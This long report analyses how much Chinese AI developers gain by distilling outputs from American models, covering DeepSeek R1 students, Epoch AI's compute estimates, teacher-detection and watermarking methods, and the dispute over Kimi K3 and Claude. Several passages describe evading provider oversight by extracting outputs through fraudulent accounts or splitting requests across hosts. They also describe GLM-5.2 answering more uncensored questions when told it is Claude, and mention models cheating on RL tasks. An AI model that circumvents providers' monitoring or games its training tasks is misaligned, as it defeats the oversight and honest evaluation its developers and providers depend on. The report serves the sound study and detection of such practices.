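In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the fine-tuned models were about as good as ChatGPT, but the models had mostly copied its style. More targeted tests showed that fine-tuning closed little of the gap between the base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered heavily. The paper concluded that open developers would gain more by building better base models.

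Base models have improved since then, and developers now have reasoning traces to train on. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned four Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on R1's roughly 800,000 examples, without any RL. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores for the Qwen students:

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH-500 (maths problems) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
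|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1 itself, 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Even the smallest student model beat GPT-4o at competition maths, where GPT-4o scored 9.3%. But it did much worse than GPT-4o at science and programming, so the skill it gained from distillation was narrow.

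DeepSeek also tested whether a student model could do as well without a teacher. It gave the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of RL, during which the model made over 5 million attempts at problems. The model then scored 47.0% on the AIME, 55.0% on GPQA Diamond and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. The distilled version scored higher on all three, by 25.6 points on the AIME, after only two or three passes through the 800,000 examples.

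This is the best public evidence that a teacher model's outputs can replace much of a developer's own compute. But DeepSeek owned the teacher and had all of its reasoning, so conditions were more favourable than they usually are for extraction.

The student's size matters even more. DeepSeek first tried RL without a teacher on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME, but it got substantial gains with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion. At 671 billion parameters, R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the AIME without a teacher, only two points below R1. A teacher is close to essential for a very small reasoning model, but apparently much less important for a large one. Kimi K3 is larger still, so the 25.6-point advantage from using a teacher at 32 billion parameters is a poor guide to how much Moonshot gained from Claude.

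*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that a base model's abilities limit what RL can achieve, while distillation from a teacher adds new ways of reasoning. It compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model with two versions of it, one trained with RL and the other distilled from R1. The models had many attempts at each problem, to test which problems they could solve at all as well as which they solved reliably. But the first reasoning models had no reasoning model to learn from, which suggests that a developer doesn't always need a teacher to get past its base model. The experiment also used small models and the RL methods of early 2025, so its findings may not apply to every model.

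Two experiments from 2026 give reason for caution about small-scale results. Both used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher guides or corrects them. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), each student answered every question several times, and the researchers used its most common answer. Distillation raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter student from 65.6% to 79.2% but did not improve the accuracy of a 0.6-billion-parameter student.

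*Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) shows how easily a scoring method can exaggerate the benefit. It reports that a student gained 11.7 points on the AIME when graded on the last number it wrote within a short limit, but the same student gained only 0.8 points when graded on a clearly marked final answer.

### Choosing a teacher

Guha and colleagues found that the strongest model isn't always the best teacher, so losing access to the latest Claude or GPT would not necessarily be a serious setback. They had three models answer the same questions, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 answers from each, and averaged the student's scores on eight tests.

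| Teacher | Student's average after training on code questions | Student's average after training on maths questions |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 30.6 |

R1 is a stronger model than QwQ-32B. It scored 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on an Indian engineering entrance exam, yet it was the worse teacher in both trials. Guha and colleagues do not establish why.

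They also tried Claude 3.7 as the teacher. When it replaced R1 for code or science questions, the students did slightly worse overall. A student trained on R1's answers to about 1,000 maths questions scored 56.7% on the AIME, while one trained on Claude's answers scored 40.0%. This gap is less surprising given that Claude 3.7 was itself worse than R1 at competition maths. Even when allowed to reason at length, it solved only about half of the AIME, while R1 solved about three-quarters.

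How a developer uses outputs can matter more than which model they come from. The final OpenThoughts student averaged 55.3 over 12 tests, compared with 42.9 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The OpenThoughts student learned from a weaker teacher than R1, but with better-chosen questions and more examples.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 was also fine-tuned on about 2.3 million traces from two Chinese open-weight models, QwQ-32B and R1.

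These results support Lambert's claim that a developer could often replace Claude with an open-weight teacher. They are weaker evidence about long programming jobs, in which a model has to use tools and recover from its mistakes over hundreds of steps, because Guha and colleagues tested maths, science and short programming problems. The campaigns that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax and Moonshot targeted programming and tool use. According to Interconnects in February, no other model quite matched Claude in those areas, but its lead was likely to shrink within months, as it already had in maths.

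### Epoch AI's estimate

In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves. Its "weak" guess was that distillation lets a developer get close to a frontier model's broad abilities with several times less compute. It thought the saving could be much larger for a narrow set of skills.

The estimate draws on the Qwen models distilled from R1. On GPQA Diamond, they matched ordinary models that had used several times more pre-training compute, and on MATH they matched models that had used at least hundreds of times more. Epoch AI distrusts so large a gap between the two tests and suspects that it reflects the choice of test as much as the method.

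*DeepSeek-R1* describes training these students by ordinary fine-tuning on text. This makes the results more relevant to extraction than Epoch AI assumed, since it believed that DeepSeek had used R1's full probabilities, which an outsider cannot get from a closed model.

Epoch AI also cites *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which reports that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as an upper limit on distillation's contribution, because the Olmo team had also improved its other training data and methods.

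Epoch AI points to the "mini" models that OpenAI distils from its larger ones. They may have several times fewer parameters, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But OpenAI has complete access to its own models, so a company working through fraudulent accounts should expect to do worse.

These comparisons measure different things: pre-training compute, training tokens and parameters. They can't be averaged into one number, and Epoch AI doesn't try. It also gives four caveats:

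- Students lose more of the teacher's ability as they get smaller.
- Distilled models may do well on popular tests but worse in general, especially where they need to recall a lot of facts.
- American companies could keep their best models to themselves or to selected customers.
- Developers still have to do large-scale RL of their own to get good reasoning across many kinds of task.

Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" without closing it. For example, if distillation made a developer's compute go three times as far, a tenfold disadvantage would effectively shrink to about 3.3-fold.

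Even that may overstate the benefit for companies such as Moonshot. In two of the three comparisons, a small student approaches the performance of a larger teacher, and in the third the student has only 32 billion parameters. The leading Chinese developers are training very large models, which can learn more without extracted outputs. Extraction also doesn't seem to eliminate most of their research costs. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

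### Does distillation matter less as RL grows?

Lambert argues that distillation is losing importance. When fine-tuning provided most of the improvement over a base model, good example answers were very useful. RL now provides a larger share, and in RL a model must learn from its own attempts. Beren Millidge agrees, saying that developers mostly use distilled data to get RL started and that the big improvements come afterwards.

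CNAS replies that a model's starting point affects all of its later training. A model that has learned from good examples can solve more of the problems in RL, so it learns from harder ones and develops better strategies.

The arithmetic of RL supports CNAS up to a point. In GRPO, DeepSeek's RL method, a model learns only from the differences between its answers to the same question. If every answer is wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing. Suppose it has a chance $p$ of solving a problem on any one attempt. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is

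$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

If a model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt is $p = 0.1\%$, its chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts is only 1.6%, so almost all the computing time spent on such problems is wasted. If a teacher's examples raise $p$ to 5%, the chance of at least one success rises to 56%. Without the examples, the model would need about 820 attempts per problem, 51 times as many, to have the same chance.

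A developer can also avoid this waste by starting with easier problems and moving on to harder ones as the model improves, or by using an open-weight teacher. Millidge thinks getting the first few successes is rarely the main obstacle. In his experience, it is harder to build varied tasks that a model can't solve by cheating and to cope with checkers that make mistakes.

DeepSeek's compute figures give a rough idea of how much it helps to start RL from good examples. R1-Zero started RL with no examples and took 101,000 H800-hours. R1 started from R1-Zero solutions that DeepSeek had cleaned up, and took 41,000 hours plus 5,000 to create the fine-tuning data. R1 did slightly better than R1-Zero on the AIME and far better at following instructions, but worse on a Chinese high-school maths olympiad. The two runs differed in other ways, but one would expect the second to be shorter if good examples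 help RL produce results sooner.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero run took 101,000 GPU hours, which comes to about $202,000 at the company's assumed price of $2 an hour. That is less than 4% of the GPU hours DeepSeek used to train V3, so even if traces from another company's model had let it skip the run, it would have saved little computing time at this stage in early 2025.

RL has grown a great deal since then, so, as Lambert says, the example answers themselves account for a smaller part of the finished model's ability. But a good start now shortens a much more expensive process. If it still saved half of the RL compute, as it may have done for R1, the saving would be far larger than $202,000. Nobody has published such a comparison for a recent frontier-sized model.

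Lambert's argument also applies better to answers and traces than to tasks. More RL requires more problems, environments and graders, and a strong model can help make all of them. Anthropic says Zhipu used Claude to write training tasks and judge its models' answers. Teacher models may therefore be becoming less important as a source of text to imitate and more important for setting up RL. That would make extraction harder to measure, because a task written by Claude leaves none of Claude's answers in the training data.

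### Can a student pass its teacher?

A student can do better than its teacher if its developer selects from the teacher's outputs. R1 solves 79.8% of AIME problems in a single attempt, and 86.7% when its most common answer from 64 attempts is used. A student trained only on outputs that reach the most common answer therefore learns from examples that are more accurate than R1's average attempt.

Guha and colleagues used this method to train a model to classify US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither. R1 got 73.9% right. They had it classify 2,000 opinions five times each, kept the answers that matched the majority, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The Qwen model's accuracy rose from 27.1% to 81.9%. When they checked the answers against experts' labels instead, its accuracy rose only slightly more, to 82.8%.

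Combining several teachers can also help. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) pooled five frontier models' predictions of what readers pay attention to in a text and trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the pooled scores. The student did about as well as the best of the five models, but slightly worse than all five combined.

Both of those tasks are narrow, and for broader ability the developer has to add training of its own. Olmo 3.1 Think, the improved 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, scored 78.1% on the 2025 AIME in Ettinger and colleagues' tests. Guha and colleagues had measured 62.7% for QwQ-32B and 60.0% for R1. If Olmo 3.1 Think had the same teachers as the rest of its family, those two models were its teachers, and it outscored both. The Olmo team credits longer RL for the improvement from version 3 to 3.1. On GPQA, however, Olmo 3.1 Think scored 57.5%, compared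 with 65.0% for QwQ-32B and 73.7% for R1. The teams ran their tests differently, but these gaps are too large to dismiss. RL with checkable answers seems to have made the model better at maths than its teachers without giving it their knowledge of science.

Distilled models can also be less consistent than their teachers. Guha and colleagues gave several models versions of a simple logic puzzle that differed only in details such as the numbers. One 32-billion-parameter distilled model solved two versions almost every time and a third version almost never, while OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were much more consistent. Distillation may not be the only cause, because QwQ-32B, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, was just as inconsistent.

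Anthropic's own models may offer a frontier example of a student model passing its teacher. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and Interconnects attributes much of this to Anthropic having distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus. Interconnects thinks it unlikely, but not impossible, that a Chinese model could pass an American teacher in the same way. However, Anthropic could use Opus as much as it liked and had plenty of compute for the rest of Sonnet's training. A Chinese developer can extract some of the same outputs, but it has to supply that compute itself.

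## How copied capability can be told from independent capability

To find out how much a Chinese model gained from extraction, researchers would have to compare it with a second model that nobody outside the company has seen. Write $D$ for the outputs that the developer extracted and $S$ for a model's score on some test. The disputed quantity is

$$\Delta = S(\text{trained with } D) - S(\text{trained without } D)$$

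with everything else about the training kept the same. Anyone can measure the first score by testing the released model. The second model probably doesn't exist, unless the developer trained one privately.

### Why nobody can run the full experiment

CNAS says an analyst would need the developer's baseline model, its private training data, and the extracted outputs, which are spread among several American companies. None of these is available. Even an analyst who had them all would need to isolate the effect of distillation with training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars today and, by Epoch AI's projection, over $1 billion by 2027. The answer could also go out of date quickly. CNAS expects the effect of using an American model as a grader to differ greatly between problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve and problems that take 10 million.

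The second model's developer could leave out $D$ without replacing it, or replace it with the next best thing, such as answers from an open-weight model. As an invented example, suppose a model would score 50 with no example answers, 65 with answers from an open-weight model and 70 with answers from Claude. Claude's answers add 20 points compared with no answers, but only 5 compared with the open-weight model's. The second comparison is the better guide to what a developer would lose if its access to Claude ended. Two people who agree on every fact about a model could still disagree about how much extraction matters, because they use different comparisons.

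The methods available to outsiders measure neither number. At best, they show that a developer collected outputs or that its model learned from a particular teacher.

### What provider logs leave out

A provider's logs of the outputs it sent are the most direct evidence of collection, although linking accounts to companies is harder. The logs don't record which outputs the developer kept, whether it trained on them, or what its model could already do.

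Logs also miss a good deal of copying. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share inputs or outputs with the model's developer. CNAS points out that a company can split its requests among several hosts, so that each sees only a fragment. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those conversations were ordinary use, so they would have looked ordinary in Anthropic's logs.

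Some logged requests may help a developer without adding any of Claude's text to its training data. According to Anthropic, Alibaba also used Claude to build internal software and to research model architecture. That help is valuable, but nobody could detect it by testing the finished model.

### Models that call themselves Claude

Some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. Lambert explains that a model trained to predict a teacher's text learns clusters of tokens that recur in it, which can include the teacher's name.

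Many models occasionally give the wrong name for themselves, though. *Who do LLMs self-identify as?*, a survey posted on the forum LessWrong, asked 190 models short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages. About 60% gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. A screenshot of one such answer is therefore very weak evidence that a model's capability was copied.

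A model that keeps giving the same wrong name is more interesting. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, an earlier survey of 102 models, found that Kimi K2.5 gave another model's name in 39% of its answers. In the larger survey, when Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude about 95% to 100% of the time. Some consistent wrong names match known teachers. Olmo's instruction-following models call themselves ChatGPT, and *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Olmo team trained Olmo 2 partly on GPT-4o's answers.

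But Claude also sometimes answers "Qwen" when asked in Chinese which model it is, and "DeepSeek" when asked in Russian. The cause is more likely to be text that Anthropic collected from the web than a secret campaign to extract Qwen's outputs.

A model can also stop calling itself Claude after its release. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it?* reports that Kimi K3 called itself Claude in 4 of 10 answers on July 17, 2026, the day after its release. Three days later the same researchers got no Claude claims, and they suspect that Moonshot had changed how it served the model. A developer can also replace Claude's name in the training data before training starts. A model that gives its own name may therefore have learned as much from Claude as one that calls itself Claude.

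Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' requests to Claude, so when researchers test the companies' models through an API, the answer "I'm Claude" could be true. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the published weights themselves.

The same LessWrong study also tested how Z.ai's GLM-5.2 behaved when told that it was Claude. Its share of uncensored answers on topics sensitive in China rose from 17% to 85%, but telling it that its developer was a Western company also raised the share, to between 62% and 81%. In one test, GLM-5.2 also began to use the phrase "I appreciate" in 61% of its answers, compared with 1% for the real Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model had apparently learned a caricature of Claude, which it could have learned from the web as easily as from Claude.

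### Statistical tests of a model's origin

Training on a teacher's text makes that text more probable to the student. Raw probabilities are a poor guide to who the teacher was, because some models write text that every model finds easy to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this by using an earlier model from the student's family as a reference. They score each candidate teacher by

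$$f = \ell_R - \ell_S$$

where $\ell_R$ and $\ell_S$ are the average loss per token of the reference and the student on the candidate's answers. (A lower loss means a higher probability.) Suppose candidate A's answers have a loss of 1.2 under the reference and 0.8 under the student, while candidate B's have 0.6 and 0.5. The student finds B's text easier to predict. But A's text has become easier by 0.4 and B's by only 0.1, so A is the likelier teacher.

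Rawat and colleagues distilled 19 student models themselves, and the method picked the right teacher out of four almost every time. They also tried it on seven public models, including the six that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and it picked R1 out of ten candidate teachers for all seven.

Deciding whether the true teacher is among the candidates at all is harder. To do this, the researchers required the leading candidate to beat the next one by a set margin, which they chose using other students. They ran the test both with and without the true teacher in the pool, so guessing would be right half the time.

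| What the researchers tested | Correct verdicts | Wrong model accused after the true teacher was removed |
|---|---|---|
| New student, familiar teacher | 63 of 76 (83%) | 0 of 19 |
| New student and new teacher | 46 of 76 (61%) | 5 of 19 |
| Public models distilled from R1, familiar teacher | 26 of 28 (93%) | 0 of 7 |

The method is therefore unreliable for a teacher that was not in its training data. To test for distillation from a new version of Claude, an investigator would first have to distil some students from it.

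The test fails worse when the teacher's reasoning is hidden. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, accuracy on the public models fell to zero. Outsiders get only answers and summaries from Claude, so they can't run the test properly on the teacher they most want to check. Anthropic could run it, because it has Claude's raw reasoning and many of the suspected models have public weights.

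Most released models have also had a lot of training since they learned from a teacher. Jang and colleagues designed a method called SCOUT for this case, and it needs only text. SCOUT replaces each word with its part of speech, so "the student checks every answer" becomes determiner, noun, verb, determiner, noun. It counts runs of three to five such tags and measures the distance $d$ between the student's patterns and each candidate's. In simplified form, the score for student $S$ and candidate $T$ is

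$$Z(S,T) = \frac{d(S,T) - \bar{d}(\text{other candidates},T)}{\sigma_T}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the other candidates' average distance from $T$ and $\sigma_T$ is how much those distances vary. A strongly negative score means that the student writes much more like $T$ than the other models do.

Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 12 public models that other groups had built from two of DeepSeek's R1-distilled students. Ten of these had gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without any more text from R1. SCOUT identified R1 as the source for all 12, on both maths and conversation prompts, but not for the two base models from before the distillation.

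The test from Rawat and colleagues also got all 12 right on maths prompts when it used the original base models as references, but only 3 when the references had already learned from R1. This would be a problem when testing Kimi, because the earlier Kimi models may have learned from Claude too.

SCOUT's results come from small student models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on a single teacher's text, whereas a frontier model may have learned from many teachers. Jang and colleagues warn that successive releases of the same model can be too alike to tell apart, and that failing to identify a teacher doesn't show that a model had none.

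The tests are so sensitive that a positive result can prove a developer trained on a teacher's text even when $\Delta$ is close to zero. Rawat and colleagues could identify the right teacher after training a student on just 32 of the teacher's answers.

Other tests check whether particular examples were in a student's distillation data. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method for doing this with questions. Given one question that was in the data and one that wasn't, the method would pick the right one about 86% of the time on one dataset, where standard methods did no better than chance. A provider could apply it to the prompts in its own logs, comparing those a suspect sent with similar prompts the suspect never sent.

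### Planted marks

Providers can make their outputs easier to trace by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical bias in the model's choice of words. A student model trained on enough of this text acquires the same bias. In *TextSeal* (2026), the watermark carried over to distilled students and was easy to detect, and it did not make the text less useful for training.

*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tied a mark to maths questions and trained student models on 1,000 examples each. When 50 of those examples were maths questions, the student reproduced the mark on 57 of 100 new maths questions, above the threshold of 22. The mark never appeared when the training examples included no maths questions.

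Detectors still need to be checked for false alarms. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), student models trained on unmarked text set off the detector slightly more often than the intended 1%. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), which tests whether one model is a fine-tuned version of another, uses unrelated control models to measure how often two models agree by coincidence.

A watermark can't help with text that extractors collected before the provider began adding it. Later training can also weaken or remove the watermark, according to research that Rawat and colleagues cite.

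### Contamination

A model can show most of these signs even if its developer extracted nothing. The web pages in its training data may contain model-written answers, as DeepSeek says V3-Base's did. Researchers also publish datasets of model answers, so a company can train on a teacher's outputs without sending the teacher any requests.

A model can also pick up Claude's habits second-hand, as Inkling may have done through Kimi. An origin test might then correctly trace those habits to Claude but misidentify who extracted them.

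Rawat and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried their method on models with unknown teachers. R1 was clearly the leading candidate for the teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which fits the dates, since R1 came out in January 2025 and QwQ-32B in March. For R1, two of the leading candidates were OpenAI's o1 and an earlier preview of QwQ. DeepSeek may have trained R1 on o1's outputs, but R1 could also resemble o1 if it learned from the QwQ preview and the preview had learned from o1. The researchers call these results preliminary, and their method assumes that each student had only one teacher.

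Contamination also complicates the missing comparison, because a model trained without $D$ would still have learned from any Claude output on the public web. Blocking fraudulent accounts would not change that, so only the capability that depends on access is relevant to whether the United States can stop the copying.

### Uneven scores and fresh tests

If Chinese models are much better at skills that can be distilled from American models than at other skills, that might be a sign of copying. According to CNAS, they come closer to American models on tests such as SWE-bench Verified, which uses real programming problems, than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Programming skill may be easier to distill. But a company with few chips might use them to train the skills that customers pay for, and CNAS concludes that the scores aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

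Kimi K3's weakness in cybersecurity raises the same difficulty. Axios reports that British and American government testers found its cyber skills significantly below those of other frontier models. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer Zvi quotes one user who suggests that American models' safeguards make cyber skills hard to distil, but who thinks weaker reasoning is the more likely cause. Another user says Moonshot may have left cyber tasks out of the training data.

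The safeguards explanation also fits badly with Anthropic's own research, which found that a distilled model can gain cyber skills from exchanges that contain little about cybersecurity. If that holds generally, the more K3 learned from Claude, the better it should have been at cybersecurity.

Tests with unpublished questions can reveal whether a model was prepared too narrowly for the well-known ones. One developer of private security tests said online that K3 did worse than Grok 4.5 on most of them. On another private test, K3 scored close to GPT-5.5. Zvi expects K3's public scores to modestly overstate its practical ability.

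A model's score on a fresh test does not by itself show whether its capability was copied. A model that passes has the skill, but it may have learned it from a teacher model, because reasoning learned that way can carry over to new problems. Failure may be the result of poor distillation or of poor independent training, since a developer can also prepare a model too narrowly with its own data.

### What dates can rule out

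A student model cannot have learned from a teacher model released after the student finished training. This is the firmest inference outsiders can make, but it requires knowing when training finished, which developers rarely disclose. The published "training cutoff" usually refers to the newest material in the pre-training data, and fine-tuning comes later.

Fine-tuning can also be quick. K3 uses about 50 billion parameters for each token, and training takes roughly six calculations per token for each of those parameters. CNAS puts R1's whole fine-tuning set at 6.4 billion tokens. Training K3 on that many tokens once would take about $1.9 \times 10^{21}$ calculations. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could do that in under an hour and a half. Even at a tenth of that speed, they would finish within a day.

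Reinforcement learning and further rounds of data preparation take much longer than fine-tuning. To get the full benefit of a new teacher model, a developer has to repeat much of that work after fine-tuning, so a teacher that appears a few weeks before a release probably adds little.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3 on July 16, 2026, and rumours that it had copied Claude began almost at once. On July 21 the company's head of business, Huang Zhenxin, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its performance to three of Moonshot's own techniques, according to UDN's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術*. Two were its attention method and Attention Residuals. The third was a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Huang said that training with it on 20 trillion tokens achieved what would normally take 40 trillion.

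The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" (Reuters, *China’s Moonshot tapped Anthropic’s Fable for latest AI model, official says*, 2026). He also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distillation and kept switching its means of access to avoid detection (Hamit, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, 2026). Researchers objected that there was no evidence for the charge (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

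The two accounts are compatible because they mostly concern different stages of training. Moonshot's techniques would improve the pre-trained model, while extracted outputs are most useful after pre-training. If the techniques explained most of K3's progress, its pre-training should be closer to the frontier than its later training. Zvi judges that the later training is closer, and gives distillation as part of the reason. This is some evidence that Moonshot's explanation is incomplete, though good reinforcement learning could produce the same pattern.

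Kratsios also said in his statement that Moonshot acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States has never allowed to be sold to China, and used similar hardware in Thailand. If Moonshot trained K3 on this hardware, some of the model's strength came from chips that the controls should have kept from the company.

The public evidence that Fable was K3's teacher is weak. Lambert thinks Fable 5 appeared too late to affect K3. Zvi disagrees and suspects much of the distillation was from Fable, though he calls it nowhere near the whole story. K3's data cutoff is reportedly early 2026, but that doesn't settle the matter because fine-tuning comes later.

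Anthropic's September report confirms neither the White House's account nor Moonshot's. Anthropic says that only one of the cases of misuse it describes, a distillation case, involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos models. It doesn't identify the case there, but the only attempt to distill Fable that it describes is Zhipu's, which Zhipu abandoned. The vast majority of the customer requests that Moonshot passed to Claude went to Opus. The report covers selected cases, and the government may know about traffic that Anthropic couldn't see. Still, Anthropic would have had strong reason to mention it if Moonshot had extracted a lot from Fable.

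K3's own outputs point weakly towards Opus. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it?* cites another study in which K3 produced the label "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", the technical name of a version from November 2025. Claude models never give such labels when they describe themselves, so K3 didn't learn it from those descriptions. The label may have come from public code or from saved API records that included the model's name.

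The style of K3's answers suggests that Claude was not its only teacher, if it was one at all. In one set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its answers, while K3 did so in 11%. K3 used em dashes in 95% of its answers and GPT-5.2 in 92%, while Sonnet used none. The other study also found K3's hidden reasoning closer in style to that of OpenAI's models.

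K3's results can be explained without an unusual source of help. A preliminary estimate puts it exactly on the trend for Chinese models on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and so has little reason to flatter a competitor, wrote that distillation could not explain away its performance. The Information reports that K3 beat Fable 5 on a coding leaderboard run by Arena, and that Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, thinks this challenges the idea that Chinese models advance only by copying. The leaderboard result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a distilled model can surpass the model it learned from in a few skills.

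Moonshot very probably trained on outputs from Claude Opus, given the extraction pipeline Anthropic describes and how consistently earlier Kimi models identified themselves as Claude. Fable probably contributed little to K3. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much worse K3 would have been without either.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

**Paired training runs.** Researchers can train small models with and without distillation and compare the results. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) trained some copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a Qwen teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers. They then compared suspect models with both groups and identified every distilled one, using a threshold expected to misclassify 2% of independent models as distilled. They tested only one teacher and one kind of student. The University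 of Virginia had proposed similar experiments in April 2025, but warned that certainty about a company's use of another model's outputs is "most likely impossible".

Chen and Du's experiment detects a teacher but does not estimate $\Delta$. To do that, researchers could train one copy of an open-weight model on Claude's traces, another on an open-weight teacher's traces, and a third on neither, then give all three the same reinforcement learning and test them on new questions. Repeating this at several sizes would show whether the benefit shrinks as models grow, as DeepSeek's experiments with R1 suggest. Anthropic is well placed to do this, since it has the traces and has already measured some of the gains in private. Publishing its scores, model sizes and numbers of exchanges would be more informative than another count of fraudulent accounts.

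**Audited data records.** An independent auditor could compare a developer's training data with a provider's logs. Neither company would have to show the other its data, because each could convert its text into short codes and let the auditor count the matches. The audit would miss answers the developer had rewritten and exchanges it had used only for grading. It would also require the developer's consent. Moonshot reportedly plans to list its shares in Hong Kong, and investors worried about sanctions might ask it for such an audit.

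**Predictions about a cut-off.** Anthropic said in October that, in early results, its new protections cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Both sides could now record their predictions. If extraction explains most of the catch-up, the next models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek should fall behind their earlier trend, especially in programming and tool use. Models from ByteDance and Tencent, which are in neither Anthropic's list nor the joint advisory, should be less affected. If Lambert is right, the accused companies should slip only a little, and mainly in fields that are new to them.

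Two things could make this test unreliable. Developers can keep using outputs they have already stored, which would delay any effect. The rule on overseas data centres also took effect only weeks after the new protections, so a shortage of chips could explain delays like those that people close to Chinese developers reported in November. Comparing progress across skills would help separate the two causes, since a chip shortage should slow progress in most skills, while losing Claude's outputs should most affect the skills that the companies had been extracting.

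## How large the gap is, and whether chips still set it

Judging whether Chinese developers are falling further behind requires knowing how far behind they were to begin with. Estimates of the gap from 2026 range from just over one month to eight months, because testers choose different tests, compare different models and count the time differently.

### The capability gap

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single underlying ability and each test a certain difficulty, then finds the values that best fit all the known results. This puts models that took different tests on the same scale. Epoch AI finds that every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

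The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, uses a similar method on tests that it runs itself. If $\theta_i$ is the ability of model $i$ and $\delta_j$ the difficulty of task $j$, the model solves the task with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

In May, CAISI (2026) scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 800, on a version of this scale where 200 points roughly triple the odds of success. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model level with GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

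Others have also estimated when the best American models were as capable as a Chinese model is now. NDTV reports an estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports one from Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, which compared the longest tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), calculates Kimi K3's lag on two indices. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity.

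| Tester | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American, since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, July | Kimi K3 on the ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
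| scaling01, July | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Mozilla, September | Open-weight and closed, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months |

Three of these rows compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is not quite the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because Alibaba offers some of its largest models only through an API.

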